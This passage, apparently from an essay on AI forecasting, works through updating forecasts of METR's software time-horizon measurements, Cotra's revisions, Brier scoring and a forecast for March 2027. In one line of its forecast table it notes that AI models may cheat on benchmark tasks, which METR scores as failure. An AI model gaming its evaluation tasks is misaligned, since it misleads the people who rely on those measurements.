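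When a result arrives, its interval determines how much weight it deserves. Suppose a forecaster expected 8 hours for Opus 4.6 and was 95% sure of a figure between 4 and 16. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. If errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale,

weight on the new result = 1 / (1 + *r*²),

where *r* is the width of the measurement's interval divided by the width of the forecast's, both in logarithms. Here *r* is 1.82 and the weight is 0.23. The revised estimate is 8 × (12/8)^0.23, or 8.8 hours. A less confident forecaster, with a range of 2 to 32 hours, should move to about 10.

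The next step is to separate news about the level from news about the rate. If horizons double every four months, one extra doubling brings every future milestone forward by four months. If the growth rate itself doubles, the wait for each milestone halves, so one that was three years away moves forward by eighteen months.

Cotra revised both the level of her forecast and its growth rate. Her January forecast implied a horizon of about 6.7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, and METR measured 1.8 times that. If she had changed only the level, her year-end median would have risen from 24 hours to 43. She raised it to over 100, which also requires a faster doubling time of about 3.5 months. METR's measurement alone could not justify the faster rate, because its interval includes 6.7 hours. But Cotra had other reasons, including the 2025 data she had neglected and Opus 4.6 solving 14 of METR's 19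 longest tasks at least some of the time.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September is a partial check:

| Forecast | Implied horizon in early September |
|---|---|
| January forecast | 15 hours |
| Higher level, same rate | 27 hours |
| Higher level and faster rate | 46 hours |
| Measured for Astra, on newer tasks | About 40 hours |

If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, it is evidence against the January forecast but is too imprecise to distinguish between the other two forecasts. Cotra was right to revise upwards, though "over 100 hours" may turn out slightly high, because growth from 40 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 85 hours at the end of December.

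Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She estimated that software improvements were arriving two to three times as fast as before. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour would be the square of that, or four to nine times. She put the current figure at perhaps ten times, because improvements get harder to find. Each step adds uncertainty, and squaring increased the ratio between the top and bottom of the range from 1.5 to 2.25. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

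thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these revisions but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. The same post argued that many of them should have revised months earlier. Both complaints can be fair. A forecaster who ignores several moderate signals may eventually make one large correction, and then give the latest report too much of the credit.

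### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On the 2022 tournament's olympiad question, where AI did reach gold, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, using the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Had AI systems fallen short of gold, the two groups would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007.

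Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 30% but reports 10% to seem sensible should expect a score 0.04 worse than if they had reported 30%. A single score is mostly luck, so an average over many forecasts is more useful. Ranges can also be scored if they come with probabilities. Cotra's January range, for example, included a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours, which anyone can score once METR has measured the year's models.

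### A complete reading of the software time horizon

The reading below uses figures available in late November 2026. It starts from Astra's 40 hours on 3 September and assumes a doubling time of 110 days, which gives 40 × 2^(209/110), or about 150 hours, by 31 March 2027, 209 days later. A doubling time of 89 days would give about 200 hours, and 207 days would give about 80 hours. The range also allows for error in the starting figure. Its 80% probability is a judgement.

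METR warns that it may measure a model some time after release or skip it altogether, so the claim includes a deadline for measurement.

| Entry | Reading |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best public model released by 31 March 2027 will have a 50% time horizon of about 150 hours on METR's software tasks. If METR has published no new figure by 30 June, the forecast is void. |
| Measure and version | The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, with METR's standard harness and cheating counted as failure. |
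| Models compared | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025, 5.3 hours on the earlier suite) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, about 40 hours on the new one). Unreleased models don't count. |
| Window | November 2025 to September 2026, because the pace changed in late 2024 and older data would understate it. |
| Curve | Exponential, doubling every 110 days. A curve with a distant ceiling would look almost the same by March. |
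| Interval | 75 to 300 hours, with 80% probability. Before March, half to double the curve's value on a model's release date. |
| Assumed causes | More computing power, reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, and AI's help with research. Companies also have to keep releasing their best models, and OpenAI has already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or the day METR changes its tasks or scoring rule, if that comes first. |
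| Results that would change it | If a leading company's new flagship has a 95% interval entirely outside the range for its release date, revise the level. If flagships from two companies miss in the same direction, revise the rate. If a retest of Opus 4.5 on the new suite gives less than 2.7 hours or more than 10.6, recalculate both. |
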